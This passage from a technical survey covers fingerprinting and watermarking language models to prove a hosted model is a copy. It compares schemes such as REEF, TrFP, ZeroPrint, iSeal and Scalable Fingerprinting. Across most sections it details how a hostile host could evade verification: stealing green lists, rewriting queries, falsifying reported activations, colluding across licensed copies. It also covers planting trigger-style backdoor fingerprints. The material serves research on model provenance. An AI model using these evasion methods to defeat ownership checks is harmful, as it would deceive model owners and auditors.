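| 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 65 | 2.4 | 0.007 |
| 91 | 6.7 | 0.00000000001 (10⁻¹¹) |

A host could simply leave out a watermark that the owner adds during decoding, so the owner has to train it into the weights. This is called distillation. The owner keeps a frozen copy of the original model, and on text from the chosen domain trains the fingerprinted model to reproduce the frozen copy's probabilities with the watermark added. On other text, a second part of the training loss penalises any token that becomes more probable than it was in the frozen copy:

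$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\tilde p_t\,\|\,p_{\theta,t}\right)+\lambda\sum_t\sum_v\max\left(p_{\theta,t}(v)-p_{0,t}(v),\,0\right)$$

Here $\tilde p_t$ is the watermarked distribution, $p_{0,t}$ is the original distribution and $p_{\theta,t}$ is the distribution of the model being trained. The first sum runs over text from the domain, such as French or health, and the second over general text. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that training costs about six dollars per model.

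### Stealing the green lists

A host has to learn which tokens are green before it can suppress them. Researchers call this watermark stealing and have mostly studied it for watermarks that companies add to their own services. *MarkSec* (2026), a comparison of attacks on watermarks, describes methods that infer the green list by comparing watermarked texts with ordinary ones, and others that query the service token by token. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) improves on an earlier method when the attacker has only 10,000 watermarked texts, but its method generates text about 1.6 times more slowly and considerably reduces the text's quality.

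A host with the weights doesn't need to collect texts in this way, because it can read the probability of every token directly. But the watermark is meant to appear only in a certain domain, and the host doesn't know which. Nasery and colleagues found that the watermark also leaks into other text. They attacked an early version of the scheme, presented in *Robust LLM Fingerprinting via Domain-Specific Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025), using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a watermark for health questions. When they started the model with only a common English word, about 35% of the texts had a p-value below 0.01, compared with the 1% expected for unmarked texts.

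That 35% may be too high. Models often repeat themselves when the prompt is almost empty, and counting the same green pair of words several times would exaggerate the evidence. Nasery and colleagues don't say whether they removed repeats, or how often the unmarked model passed the same test. But the rest of the attack worked, so there must have been some leakage.

The host next compares its copy with another model that uses the same tokenizer. For a token $t_2$ that follows $t_1$ after some earlier text $S$, it computes

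$$s=\log\frac{p_{\text{copy}}(t_2\mid S,t_1)}{p_{\text{other}}(t_2\mid S,t_1)}$$

Suppose the copy gives "then" a probability of 12% after "and", and the other model gives it 4%. The ratio of 3 could mean that "then" is green or that the two models differ. To distinguish these, the host repeats the comparison with many different texts before "and". Ordinary differences should vary with the context, but the watermark always raises the probability of the same tokens after "and". Nasery and colleagues combined the largest ratio with a measure of how consistently high the ratios were, and most of the tokens that scored well on both were green.

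They did this for several thousand common words. While serving answers, the host looks up the last word and lowers the scores of the tokens it believes are green after that word. An answer counted as evading the test if its p-value was at least 0.01. The ASR was 65% over 100 health queries, at a utility of about 92%. The median p-value rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.05. For a full 200-token answer, this corresponds to a fall from 91 green tokens to 60.

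The choice of comparison model probably helped the host. Nasery and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.2, including the one from which Meta had made the model under attack, though not the original model without the fingerprint. A host would have no comparison model this similar if the owner released only a fingerprinted model with its own tokenizer. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026), which recovers the green lists of a different kind of watermark, also relies on comparing token probabilities with those of the base model.

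Making the green list depend on the previous two tokens instead of one should also make stealing harder, because the host would have to learn a separate list for every pair of tokens. But the watermark would be easier to remove by rewriting, since each changed token would affect more lists.

### Whether the later paper answers the attack

Gloaguen and colleagues later retitled their paper *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. The paper tests 25 common changes to a served model and five aimed at this fingerprint. The verifier sends 1,000 French queries, joins the answers, counts each repeated pair of tokens only once and computes a single *z*. The verifier detected the fingerprint in every run on all three models.

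The tests include answer rewriting, which earlier studies had not applied to planted fingerprints. The fingerprint success rate (FSR) here is the share of five complete verification attempts that succeeded. For Instructional Fingerprinting, an attempt succeeded if at least one of its eight queries produced a match. The ranges cover the three models.

| What the host does to each answer | Watermark | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting |
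|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases it | 100% | 100% | 0–100% |
| Translates it into Chinese and back with one model | 100% | 100% | 0–100% |
| Does the same with a different model for each direction | 100% | 0% | 0–40% |

The results for Instructional Fingerprinting mostly fit the expectation that a secret word survives rewording. The watermark's survival is more surprising. Rewritten text still keeps some of the original word pairs, and across 1,000 answers a small surplus of green tokens is enough to detect the watermark. Even a paraphraser trained to remove this type of watermark only delayed detection until about 50 queries.

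Making the model answer in English didn't help the host either. The French queries still activated the watermark, though it appeared more weakly in the English answers. The paper doesn't test a host that translates French queries into English before they reach the model. That attack looks more dangerous, because the model is trained not to show the watermark in English conversations.

To test stealth, Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to judge whether queries and answers belonged to a fingerprint test. It flagged none of the French queries and relatively few of the answers. They told it to look for fingerprints in general, not for an unusual number of French questions, and gave it each query separately.

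None of these tests addresses Nasery and colleagues' attack, which the paper doesn't cite. The most relevant experiment measures leakage, and its result appears to contradict Nasery and colleagues' findings. Gloaguen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a watermark for mathematics, leaving out the part of the training that protects other domains, and still found no detectable signal with 1,000 queries about code, medicine or general subjects.

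Both results could be correct. The two teams used different models and domains, and mathematics leaves little choice of words, so a watermark there is weaker and leaks less. Gloaguen and colleagues also sent normal requests, while Nasery and colleagues gave the model only a single starting word, unlike anything a customer would send. The watermark may be undetectable in ordinary use outside its domain but still detectable by a host that can give the model any input. Repeating the single-word test on the models from the later paper would settle the question.

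### Adding up many answers

The 65% ASR depends on Nasery and colleagues judging each answer separately. Under their attack, 35 of the 100 answers still had a p-value below 0.01, whereas an unrelated model should produce about one. A verifier who looked at all 100 together would have no doubt that the model carried the fingerprint.

Joining the answers makes better use of weak evidence. Suppose the host's filter leaves 60 green tokens in every 200-token answer. One answer has a *z* of 1.6, which is too low to count as proof. Ten such answers contain 600 green tokens out of 2,000, where chance predicts 500, and *z* rises to 5.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in eight million tests. In general, *z* grows with the square root of the number of answers, so to evade a verifier who collects many answers, the host has to remove almost the whole surplus of green tokens.

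Suppressing green tokens more strongly makes the host's model less useful. It could also push their share well below a quarter, a shortage as improbable in an unrelated model as a surplus. The published test detects only a surplus, but a verifier could check for both.

The same arithmetic would magnify any error in the test, so the test has to be accurate for unmarked text, and there is good evidence that it is. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the unmarked model looked no more suspicious as the number of queries grew. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and redrew the secret key 10,000 times. The standard deviation of *z* stayed within 1% of its theoretical value.

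### What the watermark costs, and how it can expose its domain

Hwang and colleagues also found that the watermark harms French text much more than the original tests suggested. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote stories in French, the watermark raised perplexity from 4.6 to 28.3 and lowered an LLM judge's average mark from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%. The earlier paper had reported almost no change in perplexity because its software computed a different quantity, the average uncertainty of the model's own predictions. It did report lower marks from a judge for French answers.

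This damage could help a host find the domain. A host that tested its copy on story writing in twenty languages might notice that only the French was oddly poor. Neither team tried this, but few domains are broad enough to be useful and easy to query, so a host could check the plausible ones one by one. Once it knew the domain, it could generate as much watermarked text as it wanted, learn the green lists from that text, and filter only answers in that domain, so its other customers would not be affected.

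A weaker watermark does less harm but is harder to detect. With δ = 2, perplexity was still more than twice that of the original model, and with δ = 1 the signal was too weak to detect reliably after changes such as pruning or further training. Hwang and colleagues therefore favour a green token only if the model already rated it almost as highly as its first choice. With their best settings on the same model, perplexity was only 2 to 4% above the original. With these settings, a single answer of about 250 tokens often contains too little evidence of the watermark, so the method depends on joining many answers.

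They did not test watermark stealing. Their version might resist it better, because it boosts a token that is green after "and" only in contexts where that token was already a strong candidate, which would dilute the boost in the host's averages. But the boost can be as large as before in those contexts, so a host that looked only at cases where the top tokens were about equally likely might still find it.

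Nasery and colleagues warn that sending many queries can also reveal the domain to the host. A thousand French questions would stand out on a service with mostly English-speaking customers, but 100 or fewer were enough in most of the published tests, and that many are easier to spread over several accounts. A host that had found the domain could answer French queries with a different model, which would lose it fewer customers than blocking French.

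## Fingerprints read from activations or from changes in answers

The host's manipulations described so far change the model's input, how its words are chosen, or its output. An activation-based fingerprint is read from the values the model computes internally, so decoding tricks and output filters don't affect it. Whether the host can interfere in some other way depends on who runs the model.

### Comparing how two models relate the same inputs

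A verifier can't simply compare two models' activations number by number. The models may have different numbers of neurons (the units that produce the activations), and anyone with the weights can reorder the neurons without changing a single answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REEF*, get around this by comparing how each model relates the inputs to one another. The verifier feeds the same *m* texts to both models and records the activations at one layer. Let *X* hold the suspect's activations, with a row for each text and a column for each neuron, and let *Y* hold those of the known model. The products

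$$K=XX^\top,\qquad L=YY^\top$$

are tables with *m* rows and *m* columns. The entry $K_{ij}$ is large if the suspect has similar activations for texts *i* and *j*. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two tables agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $H=I-\frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts each neuron's average activation. CKA lies between 0 and 1. If each model had only one neuron, it would be the square of the correlation between the two lists of activations. Reordering the neurons reorders the columns of *X*, which leaves $XX^\top$ unchanged. If every activation is multiplied by the same positive number, that number cancels out of the fraction.

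With 200 questions and Llama-2-7B as the known model, derived models had an average CKA of 0.96 and unrelated models 0.24. Llemma-7B, which was built from Llama-2-7B with 700 billion tokens of further training, still scored 0.996.

AttnDiff, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, takes its fingerprint from attention, the part of a model that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The method uses 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "never" or "always" in a statement about whether parallel lines intersect. Each attention head produces a table of weights for each sentence. The verifier subtracts one table from the other and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference, which measure how strong its main patterns are. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 3,072 numbers per pair. The verifier then compares two models' numbers using CKA.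 Related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22.

### High similarity between unrelated models

Those gaps may be too optimistic. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, computed CKA for two unrelated sets of random numbers and got a score of 0.976 with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons.

This happens because long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Each table then has large entries on its diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, and entries near zero elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. For independent normal random numbers, CKA is about *d*/(*d* + *m*), where *d* is the number of neurons and *m* the number of inputs. Here that is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. A corrected formula that ignores the diagonals lowered the score to 0.001.

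Seven models from five developers, none derived from another, were still similar after the correction, with an average CKA of 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so a large part of the similarity comes from training. Models that learn from similar data apparently represent it in similar ways.

In a larger comparison by Tang and colleagues, unrelated pairs had an average score of 0.73 with REEF and 0.75 with AttnDiff. With a threshold of 0.5, REEF would have classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related. A higher threshold would do better, but the scores of some related and unrelated pairs overlapped. Tang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and mostly on newer models than those in the REEF paper, which may explain some of the disagreement.

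Their method, TrFP, follows the activations from layer to layer. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the list of activations for a text's last token after *l* layers. For each layer, TrFP records how far the list moves relative to its length:

$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\|h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}$$

It also records how much this ratio differs from the previous layer's, and how far the list has moved from its starting point. If a model had two neurons and a layer moved the activations from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the ratio would be 1/5. Swapping the two neurons throughout the model would make this a move from (4, 3) to (5, 3), which has the same ratio.

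For each layer, the verifier subtracts the average over all texts, rescales the three measures and compares the two models' patterns. With 200 texts, related pairs scored 0.89 on average and unrelated pairs 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 classified all 770 pairs correctly.

### Running the weights and trusting a report

All three papers assume that the verifier can see inside the suspect model. This is possible when someone has published the weights or a court or an auditor has obtained them. The verifier then chooses the exact input and reads the activations directly, with no system prompt and none of the host's filters or rewriters.

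If the host serves an unchanged copy, a verifier with the weights hardly needs activations, since comparing the two files would be enough to identify it. Activation-based fingerprints are more useful when somebody has altered the weights. Even then, methods that examine only the weights do better on LeaFBench. Shao, Li and colleagues report AUCs of 0.994 and 0.995 for two weight-only methods, 0.896 for the activation-based REEF, and at most 0.712 for methods that use answers alone. The host can still hand over a different model from the one it serves, and no analysis of the files can reveal this.

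If the host keeps the weights, runs the verifier's texts itself and reports the activations, it can alter the texts before the model processes them. AttnDiff looks vulnerable to a rewriter that corrects errors. If the rewriter changes "always" to "never" in the sentence about parallel lines, the two sentences in the pair become identical and their attention tables no longer differ.

The host can also falsify the activations it reports. The simplest way is to run an unrelated model and send its activations instead. The host could also send the real activations in the wrong order, for example by giving those for the first text as those for the fifth. CKA ignores the order of the neurons but depends on the order of the texts, so the score should fall sharply. Even a small drop might be enough, because in one of Tang and colleagues' tests, REEF's average was 0.84 for related pairs and 0.72 for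 unrelated ones.

TrFP has a different weakness, because its proof that reordering the neurons has no effect assumes the same order in every layer. A host could report each layer in a different order, so that the verifier subtracts one neuron's activation from another's. In the two-neuron example, reporting the second layer as (5, 3) while leaving the first as (3, 4) would raise the ratio from 0.2 to 0.45. REEF would not be affected, because it compares one layer at a time.

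These attacks follow from the formulas, and the papers on REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP do not test them. In the nearest experiment, from the REEF paper, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reordered the neurons and multiplied activations by 0.8. The similarity stayed at 1 because neither change can affect CKA. LeaFBench includes some models with query rewriting, but Shao, Li and colleagues report separate results for hostile manipulation only for methods that use answers alone.

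The other evasion tests change the weights. Tang and colleagues, for example, trained two models to score low on TrFP. The similarity fell towards −1, the lowest possible score, on the texts used in this training, but stayed above 0.5 on the verifier's private texts. Stronger training damaged the models. The private texts protect the test only while the host doesn't know them. A host that runs the test itself sees them as soon as the verifier sends them, and could prepare for the next test if the verifier reused them.

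### Estimating sensitivity from answers

A verifier with only ordinary API access can learn something about a model's inner workings by changing a query slightly and observing how the answer changes. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ZeroPrint, a method that builds a fingerprint from these changes.

Its justification starts with a single unit of a neural network, which turns an input *X* into an output *Y*:

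$$Y=f(WX+K),\qquad \frac{dY}{dX}=W f'(WX+K)$$

The output passes the weight *W* through a function *f* that can make different values hard to tell apart, while the derivative also contains *W* as a plain factor. Shao, Chen and colleagues compare the two by Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation could estimate an unknown number. Under a linear approximation, the derivative carries at least four times as much information about *W* as the output.

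The argument is less helpful for a whole language model. ZeroPrint can't observe the derivative, so it estimates the derivative from answers, and no calculation on those answers can contain more information about the weights than the answers themselves. (The proof uses this principle at another step.) If ZeroPrint works better than comparing answers directly, it must be because its queries are more informative or because subtraction removes irrelevant differences.

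The estimate takes six steps:

1. The verifier takes the first 20 words of two programming exercises and asks the model to complete each.
2. It makes four altered copies of each query by replacing three words with similar ones. A program chooses the replacements from lists of related words, with odd results: in one published example "Write a function" became "Book a function", and "True" became "Fact".
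3. It sends all ten queries 20 times each, 200 in total, because answers vary at random.
4. A separate program turns the meaning of every query and answer into a vector of 768 numbers. The verifier averages the vectors of the 20 answers to each query.
5. For each altered copy *j*, it subtracts the original query's vector from the altered one's to get $\Delta x_j$, and does the same with the averaged answers to get $\Delta y_j$.
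6. It looks for a matrix *J* that predicts the changes in the answers from the changes in the queries:

$$\min_J\sum_{j=1}^{4}\|\Delta y_j-J\,\Delta x_j\|^2+\alpha\|J\|^2$$

The second term favours small entries. The verifier averages the matrices for the two exercises to get the fingerprint. A high correlation between two models' matrices suggests that one derives from the other.

Each matrix has 589,824 entries but is calculated from only four observed changes, so it is a very rough estimate of the model's sensitivity. The second term largely determines this estimate. Using 14 altered copies per exercise instead of four raised the AUC on LeaFBench from 0.720 to 0.778 but required 600 queries instead of 200. Collecting one answer per query instead of 20 lowered the AUC to 0.607.

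ZeroPrint's default AUC of 0.720 exceeds TRAP's 0.712 by less than the variation between repeated trials. The improvement is clearer at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where ZeroPrint recognised 37% of related models and TRAP 23%, but ZeroPrint would still miss most copies.

### Two stress tests

Shao, Chen and colleagues tested ZeroPrint against two kinds of manipulation on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one, a small model with 0.5, 1 or 2 billion parameters paraphrased every query. In the other, the host added random noise to the token scores, with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The figures are correlations between the same model's fingerprints before and after the manipulation.

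| What the host does | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with a 0.5B model | 0.878 | 0.875 |
| Paraphrases with a 1B model | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| Paraphrases with a 2B model | 0.881 | 0.904 |
| Adds noise of 0.05 | 0.865 | 0.887 |
| Adds noise of 0.10 | 0.894 | 0.868 |
| Adds noise of 0.15 | 0.868 | 0.903 |

All twelve figures are high. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.943 against itself and between 0.529 and 0.578 against three unrelated models, but the stress tests did not include unrelated models. If a paraphraser makes every model's answers change in more similar ways, the scores of unrelated models could also rise towards 0.88, and the verifier could no longer tell them from copies. The high figures show that the fingerprint persisted, but not how often the verifier would detect copies or raise false alarms under attack.

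The noise was also mild. At the highest setting, it typically changes the odds between two tokens by about a quarter, so odds of 99 to 1 would usually stay above 75 to 1. Averaging 20 answers removes much of the remaining noise. A larger paraphraser might be a harder test than these three.

### Why changes can cancel a distortion, and when they don't

There is a good reason to expect some robustness. Let $g(q)$ be the average vector of the model's answers to a query *q*, and let $c(q)$ be the shift that the host's manipulation adds. For an altered query $q'$, the verifier observes the change

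$$g(q')-g(q)+\big[c(q')-c(q)\big]$$

If the host shifts every answer equally, the bracket is zero. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with the original answer at (2, 5) and the altered one at (3, 4), so the change is (1, −1). If a polite style adds (4, 0) to both, the answers move to (6, 5) and (7, 4), but the change is still (1, −1). A comparison of the answers themselves would include the whole shift. Halving every change would do no harm either, because correlation does not depend on overall size.

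A host can defeat this by making the shift depend on the query. It could keep several house styles and choose one based on each query's wording. A repeated query would get the same style each time, so averaging would not remove the shift, while each altered copy would probably get a different style. The difference in style might then affect the answers much more than changing three words does. Customers would notice the service's tone changing from one question to the next.

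A rewriter that repairs queries would be less noticeable. If it corrects "Book a function" to "Write a function" and "Fact" to "True", all four altered copies turn back into the original. The model then answers the same query every time, and its answers differ only by random variation between samples. Because a correlation ignores the size of the changes, the verifier would be comparing these tiny random differences with the known model's real ones, and the score should fall towards zero. Shao, Chen and colleagues did not test such a rewriter, and their small paraphrasers evidently left enough of the alterations in place.

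Repairing queries would help many customers, but it would hurt those who ask about the errors themselves or use unusual names in their code. If altering a query changes the answer no more than repeating it does, the verifier can also infer that something is correcting the queries, but not which model is answering.

The verifier could respond with changes to the request that a rewriter can't undo without giving customers wrong answers, such as asking for the largest number in a list instead of the smallest. But any competent model would change its program in much the same way, so the differences in the program would probably reveal less about which model wrote it.

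### SetPrint and Stemma

*SetPrint* (2026) keeps the idea of measuring changes but drops the matrix. The verifier uses four programming exercises and makes four altered copies of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. With ten answers to each query, this again takes 200 queries and gives 16 changes per model. The verifier scales every change to length 1 and subtracts the model's average change. If $r_i^S$ and $r_i^T$ are the scaled changes of the source and the suspect for the same altered query, the score is

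$$\tau=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(r_i^S-\bar r^S\right)\cdot\left(r_i^T-\bar r^T\right)$$

Subtracting the average removes anything that all of a model's changes have in common. This could help if a host treats misspelled queries differently from clean ones, for example by adding the same polite remark to each answer to the misspelled ones. Subtracting the original answer in step one would not remove the remark, but subtracting the average should remove much of it. Some would remain because of the scaling between the two subtractions.

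On LeaFBench, SetPrint's AUC was 0.776, or 0.755 without subtracting the average. ZeroPrint's was 0.721 in the same team's run. SetPrint recognised 40% of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In the SetPrint experiments, shuffling the suspect's changes among the four copies of the same exercise lowered the AUC only to 0.746, while shuffling them across exercises reduced it to chance. Most of the signal therefore depends on the exercise and not on which letters the verifier swapped. A rewriter that altered the misspellings without removing them might do little damage, but a spelling corrector that removed them all would leave no real changes to measure. Correcting spelling also takes less work than repairing ZeroPrint's wrong words, which are real words in the wrong place.

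Stemma, the multiple-choice method from Zhang, Safronov and Martin, uses only the option the model chooses, rather than subtracting answers. A distortion that doesn't change the choice therefore has no effect. Asking the 40 selected questions with the options in four different orders gives 160 choices to compare with the source's. The source prefers its wrong options by a wide margin, so the choices can withstand small disturbances.

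| | ZeroPrint | SetPrint | Stemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier alters | Three words | Letters in five words | Order of the options |
| What it compares | Estimated sensitivity | Changes in meaning | Chosen options |
| Answers needed | 200 | 200 | 160, plus a few to set up the format |
| AUC on LeaFBench | 0.720 | 0.776 | – |
| AUC on Stemma's main benchmark | 0.617 | – | 0.967 |
| Test against a manipulating host | Small paraphrasers and noise | No separate result | None |

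SetPrint and Stemma have not been tested on the same benchmark, so their AUCs aren't directly comparable. Stemma's lead over ZeroPrint is also partly due to the format of the queries. Many of the tests compared a base model, which received plain text, with a chat model, which received the same text inside a chat template. Stemma picks a suitable question format for each model, while the older methods were run with mismatched formats. When Zhang, Safronov and Martin used plain text throughout, Model Provenance Testing, which checks how often two models predict the same next token, reached an AUC of 0.988 against Stemma's 0.965. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Stemma still recognised 90% of related models, against 82% for the best of the other methods.

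Neither SetPrint nor Stemma reports separate results for hosts that manipulate queries or answers. SetPrint's overall score includes the few hostile cases in LeaFBench, while Stemma's tests leave such hosts out.

A spelling corrector shouldn't harm Stemma, because its questions contain no errors to correct. A paraphraser might, because the selection process checks that the source model keeps its wrong choice when the options are reordered, but not when the question is reworded, and a clearer wording could lead the model to the right answer. The verifier could paraphrase the candidate questions in advance, test them on its own copy of the source model, and keep those on which the model still makes the same mistake.

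## Verification designed for a hostile host

A verifier who expects tampering can decide before the test how to write the queries, how much damage to tolerate in an answer and how many matches to require. In *iSeal* (2026), Xiong, Wu and colleagues designed a fingerprint for use against a host that controls everything between query and answer. They had lawsuits in mind, where an owner must reveal at least one secret query and its answer to prove a claim. The host can then pass the pair on to others who run copies of the same model.

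### A key kept outside the model

The scheme, also called iSeal, involves two trusted parties besides the owner and the host: a registration authority, and a judge who acts as the verifier. It works in four steps:

1. The authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such keys, so two owners will practically never have the same one.
2. A standard cryptographic function turns the key into the settings of a small encoder, a network of two linear layers that converts a text into a meaningless string.
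3. The owner trains the model to reverse the process, so that it outputs the original text when it receives the encoded one. The encoder stays fixed during this training.
4. In a dispute, the judge encodes a registered text, sends the string to the suspect service and compares the answer with the original.

The host's copy can decode these strings, but the host can't produce new ones because it lacks the encoder. The judge uses a different text in each dispute, so a leaked pair doesn't reveal the next query. Xiong and colleagues tested this by training fingerprinted models to forget one leaked pair. Instructional Fingerprinting and an older backdoor scheme lost much of their FSR within a few rounds, while iSeal's stayed at 100%.

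Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that a few observed pairs can't reveal the encoder, but it shows only that every number in the encoded text depends on every number in the original. Because the layers are linear, they combine into a single matrix, $y=M(K)\,x$, where *K* is the key, *x* the original text as a list of numbers and *y* the encoded version. If *x* has *d* numbers, *d* independent pairs are enough to solve for the whole matrix. Each test gives the host one pair, since the host sees both the query and its own model's answer. One lawsuit would reveal little, but a long series of tests could in principle expose the encoder.

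A stronger cipher would prevent this, but the model also has to learn to reverse it. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the encoder with AES, a widely used encryption standard, the FSR was between 0 and 2% after the same amount of training.

### Repairing a damaged answer

iSeal doesn't require the answer to match the original exactly. The judge compares the two texts by their BLEU score, which measures how many short sequences of words they share, and accepts any score above a threshold. To set the threshold, the owner scores models with and without the fingerprint, fits a bell curve to each group and takes the point where the curves cross.

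The model also learns to give its answer in a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundant symbols so that a decoder can repair errors. If *n* symbols of text become *N* symbols of code, the decoder can correct up to

$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{N-n}{2}\right\rfloor$$

wrong symbols. With 8 symbols of text in a code of 24, for example, any 8 of the 24 could be wrong.

This guarantee holds only if the host changes at most *t* symbols, and the host decides how many to change. The code also relies on each symbol staying in its place. The full-length version of the paper, *iSeal* (2025), lists insertions and deletions among the changes its theorem covers, but deleting the first symbol moves all the others forward by one, so nearly every position is wrong. Where iSeal survived deletions in tests, it was probably in large part because the BLEU comparison is tolerant.

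### What iSeal was tested against

Xiong and colleagues altered answers by deleting words, adding words, substituting synonyms, paraphrasing the answer, mixing it with other text, and replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. They report an FSR of 100% for iSeal under all six attacks, while earlier methods fell as low as 0%.

The comparison favours iSeal because it required exact matches from the earlier methods, so one changed letter counted as a failure. Instructional Fingerprinting did much better against paraphrased answers in the watermark study by Gloaguen and colleagues, where one match among eight queries was enough. Much of iSeal's advantage may therefore come from its matching rule, which other schemes could adopt.

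The fingerprint also reduces accuracy somewhat. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, three of the four models lost one to three percentage points, but Mistral-7B fell from 64% to 55%.

The larger gap is the attacks that iSeal's tests leave out. The judge's queries are strings of hexadecimal digits, which a perplexity filter should block easily, but the tests include no input filter. Xiong and colleagues count the unnatural input as an advantage because it interferes less with normal use. The tests also omit hosts that suppress likely words during decoding, combine several models or replace the whole answer. Error correction can't repair an answer that contains nothing of the original. An ensemble looks especially dangerous because unrelated models couldn't decode the string, so they wouldn't support the copied model's answer.

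*From Bits to Beliefs* retested iSeal on three models left unmodified after fingerprinting. The FSR was 100% on Qwen3-8B and 90% on Llama-3.2-3B, but only 10% on Llama-3-8B. A rate that low before any attack suggests that the fingerprint training failed on that model. *iSeal* reports 100% on a Llama 3 model, so the scheme may be sensitive to how the owner trains it.

### Error correction with ordinary questions

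*From Bits to Beliefs* proposes SimPrint, which uses the same kind of code without the strange queries. The verifier asks 192 natural questions, each with two acceptable answers, and each answer supplies one bit. The bits form 24 eight-bit symbols, which encode the owner's eight-character name. A secret seed selects half of the questions, and the owner edits the model to prefer the answer it would not normally give to them. The model keeps its usual answers to the other half.

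A refusal or an unclear answer does less damage than a wrong one, because the decoder knows where the gap is. With *e* wrong and *r* missing symbols, decoding succeeds if

$$2e+r\le 16$$

In tests with six system prompts, paraphrased queries and slightly altered queries, the verifier always recovered the name. But the margin for error is smaller than the formula implies, because one wrong bit makes the whole symbol wrong. If 5% of the answers are wrong at random, each symbol has a 66% chance of being correct, so about eight of the 24 will be wrong, which is the limit. The experimental results are consistent with this estimate, since decoding worked when 97% of the bits were right and failed at 91%.

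Yet 91% is overwhelming evidence of a copy. Since the seed selects the edited half at random, an unrelated model should match about 96 of the 192 expected answers, with a standard deviation of about 7. A model that gets 91% right matches about 174, which is 11 standard deviations above chance. SimPrint rejects this model because its rule requires the complete name, but a verifier who counted the matches would have identified it as a copy.

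### Thousands of pairs, each used once

Counting works best with many queries, but the host can record each query and block it in future, so the verifier may not be able to reuse it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore assume that each fingerprint works only once, which is why Scalable Fingerprinting needs so many fingerprints.

Earlier schemes couldn't supply so many natural-looking pairs. When the answers were random words, the model's general performance dropped sharply beyond 256 pairs, because training had to push it towards words to which it assigned almost no probability. Perinucleus sampling solves this by choosing answers that are unusual but sensible.

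A language model writes the opening of an ordinary sentence, which serves as the query. The owner ranks the possible next words by probability and sets aside the most likely ones, called the "nucleus", until their total probability reaches 80%. The secret answer is picked at random from the next three words. For example, suppose the query is "Every morning she drank a cup of" and the model gives "coffee" 60%, "tea" 22%, "cocoa" 5%, "milk" 3% and "water" 2% (invented figures). The nucleus is "coffee" and "tea", so the answer will be "cocoa", "milk" or "water". If the owner derives the random choice from a secret key and a hash of the query, the answers are also tied to the queries, as in Chain&Hash.

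Two safeguards limit the damage from training. After each step, the owner averages the new weights with the original ones, and the training data includes ordinary text written by the original model. With 1,024 pairs and both safeguards, a Llama-3.1-8B model averaged 61.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.8 when the answers were random words. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues used up to 24,576 pairs without a significant loss. That is enough for 192 separate tests of 128 queries each.

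### Licensees that compare their copies

An owner who licenses a model to several hosts can put different fingerprints in each copy to find out whose copy leaked. But hosts that pool their copies can send every query to all of them. If one copy gives an odd answer and the others don't, the hosts have found a fingerprint and can return a different answer or refuse to answer.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues counter this by letting copies share fingerprints at random. Each copy receives each of the *M* fingerprints with probability *p*, independently of the others. When a suspect service gives a fingerprint answer, every copy that carries that fingerprint gets a point, and the verifier names the copy with the most points.

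The defence works because some fingerprints will be in all the pooled copies, so the hosts can't find them by comparing copies. If there are $M$ fingerprints and each copy carries any given one with probability $p$, *K* colluding hosts will share $Mp^K$ of them on average. The main simulation had 2,048 released copies, three colluding hosts and a *p* of 0.243. With 2,048 fingerprints, each copy carries about 500, and about 29 are in all three pooled copies. If the hosts refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, each guilty copy scores about 29, while an innocent one scores about 7 because it carries only a quarter of those fingerprints. The verifier named a guilty copy almost every time once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints, even against the hosts' best strategy.

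Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of fingerprints that guarantees detection grows in proportion to

$$2^K K^{K+1}\log(N/\delta)$$

where *N* is the number of copies and δ the accepted risk of failure. Going from three colluding hosts to four multiplies the requirement by about 25. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues reply that *K* hosts must run *K* models for every query, so large groups would be too expensive. The number of copies matters far less because it appears only inside the logarithm.

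The guarantee also assumes that the hosts return any answer on which all the pooled copies agree. A host can break this assumption by suppressing overconfident words, or by adding an unrelated model to the group and keeping only the words that this model would also use. The defence therefore protects against hosts that only compare fingerprinted copies, but not against hosts that also use the attacks on decoding described earlier.

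### What a few surviving matches prove

The strength of a claim depends on how often the surviving matches would occur by chance. If an unrelated model would match each query with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least *m* matches in *M* queries is

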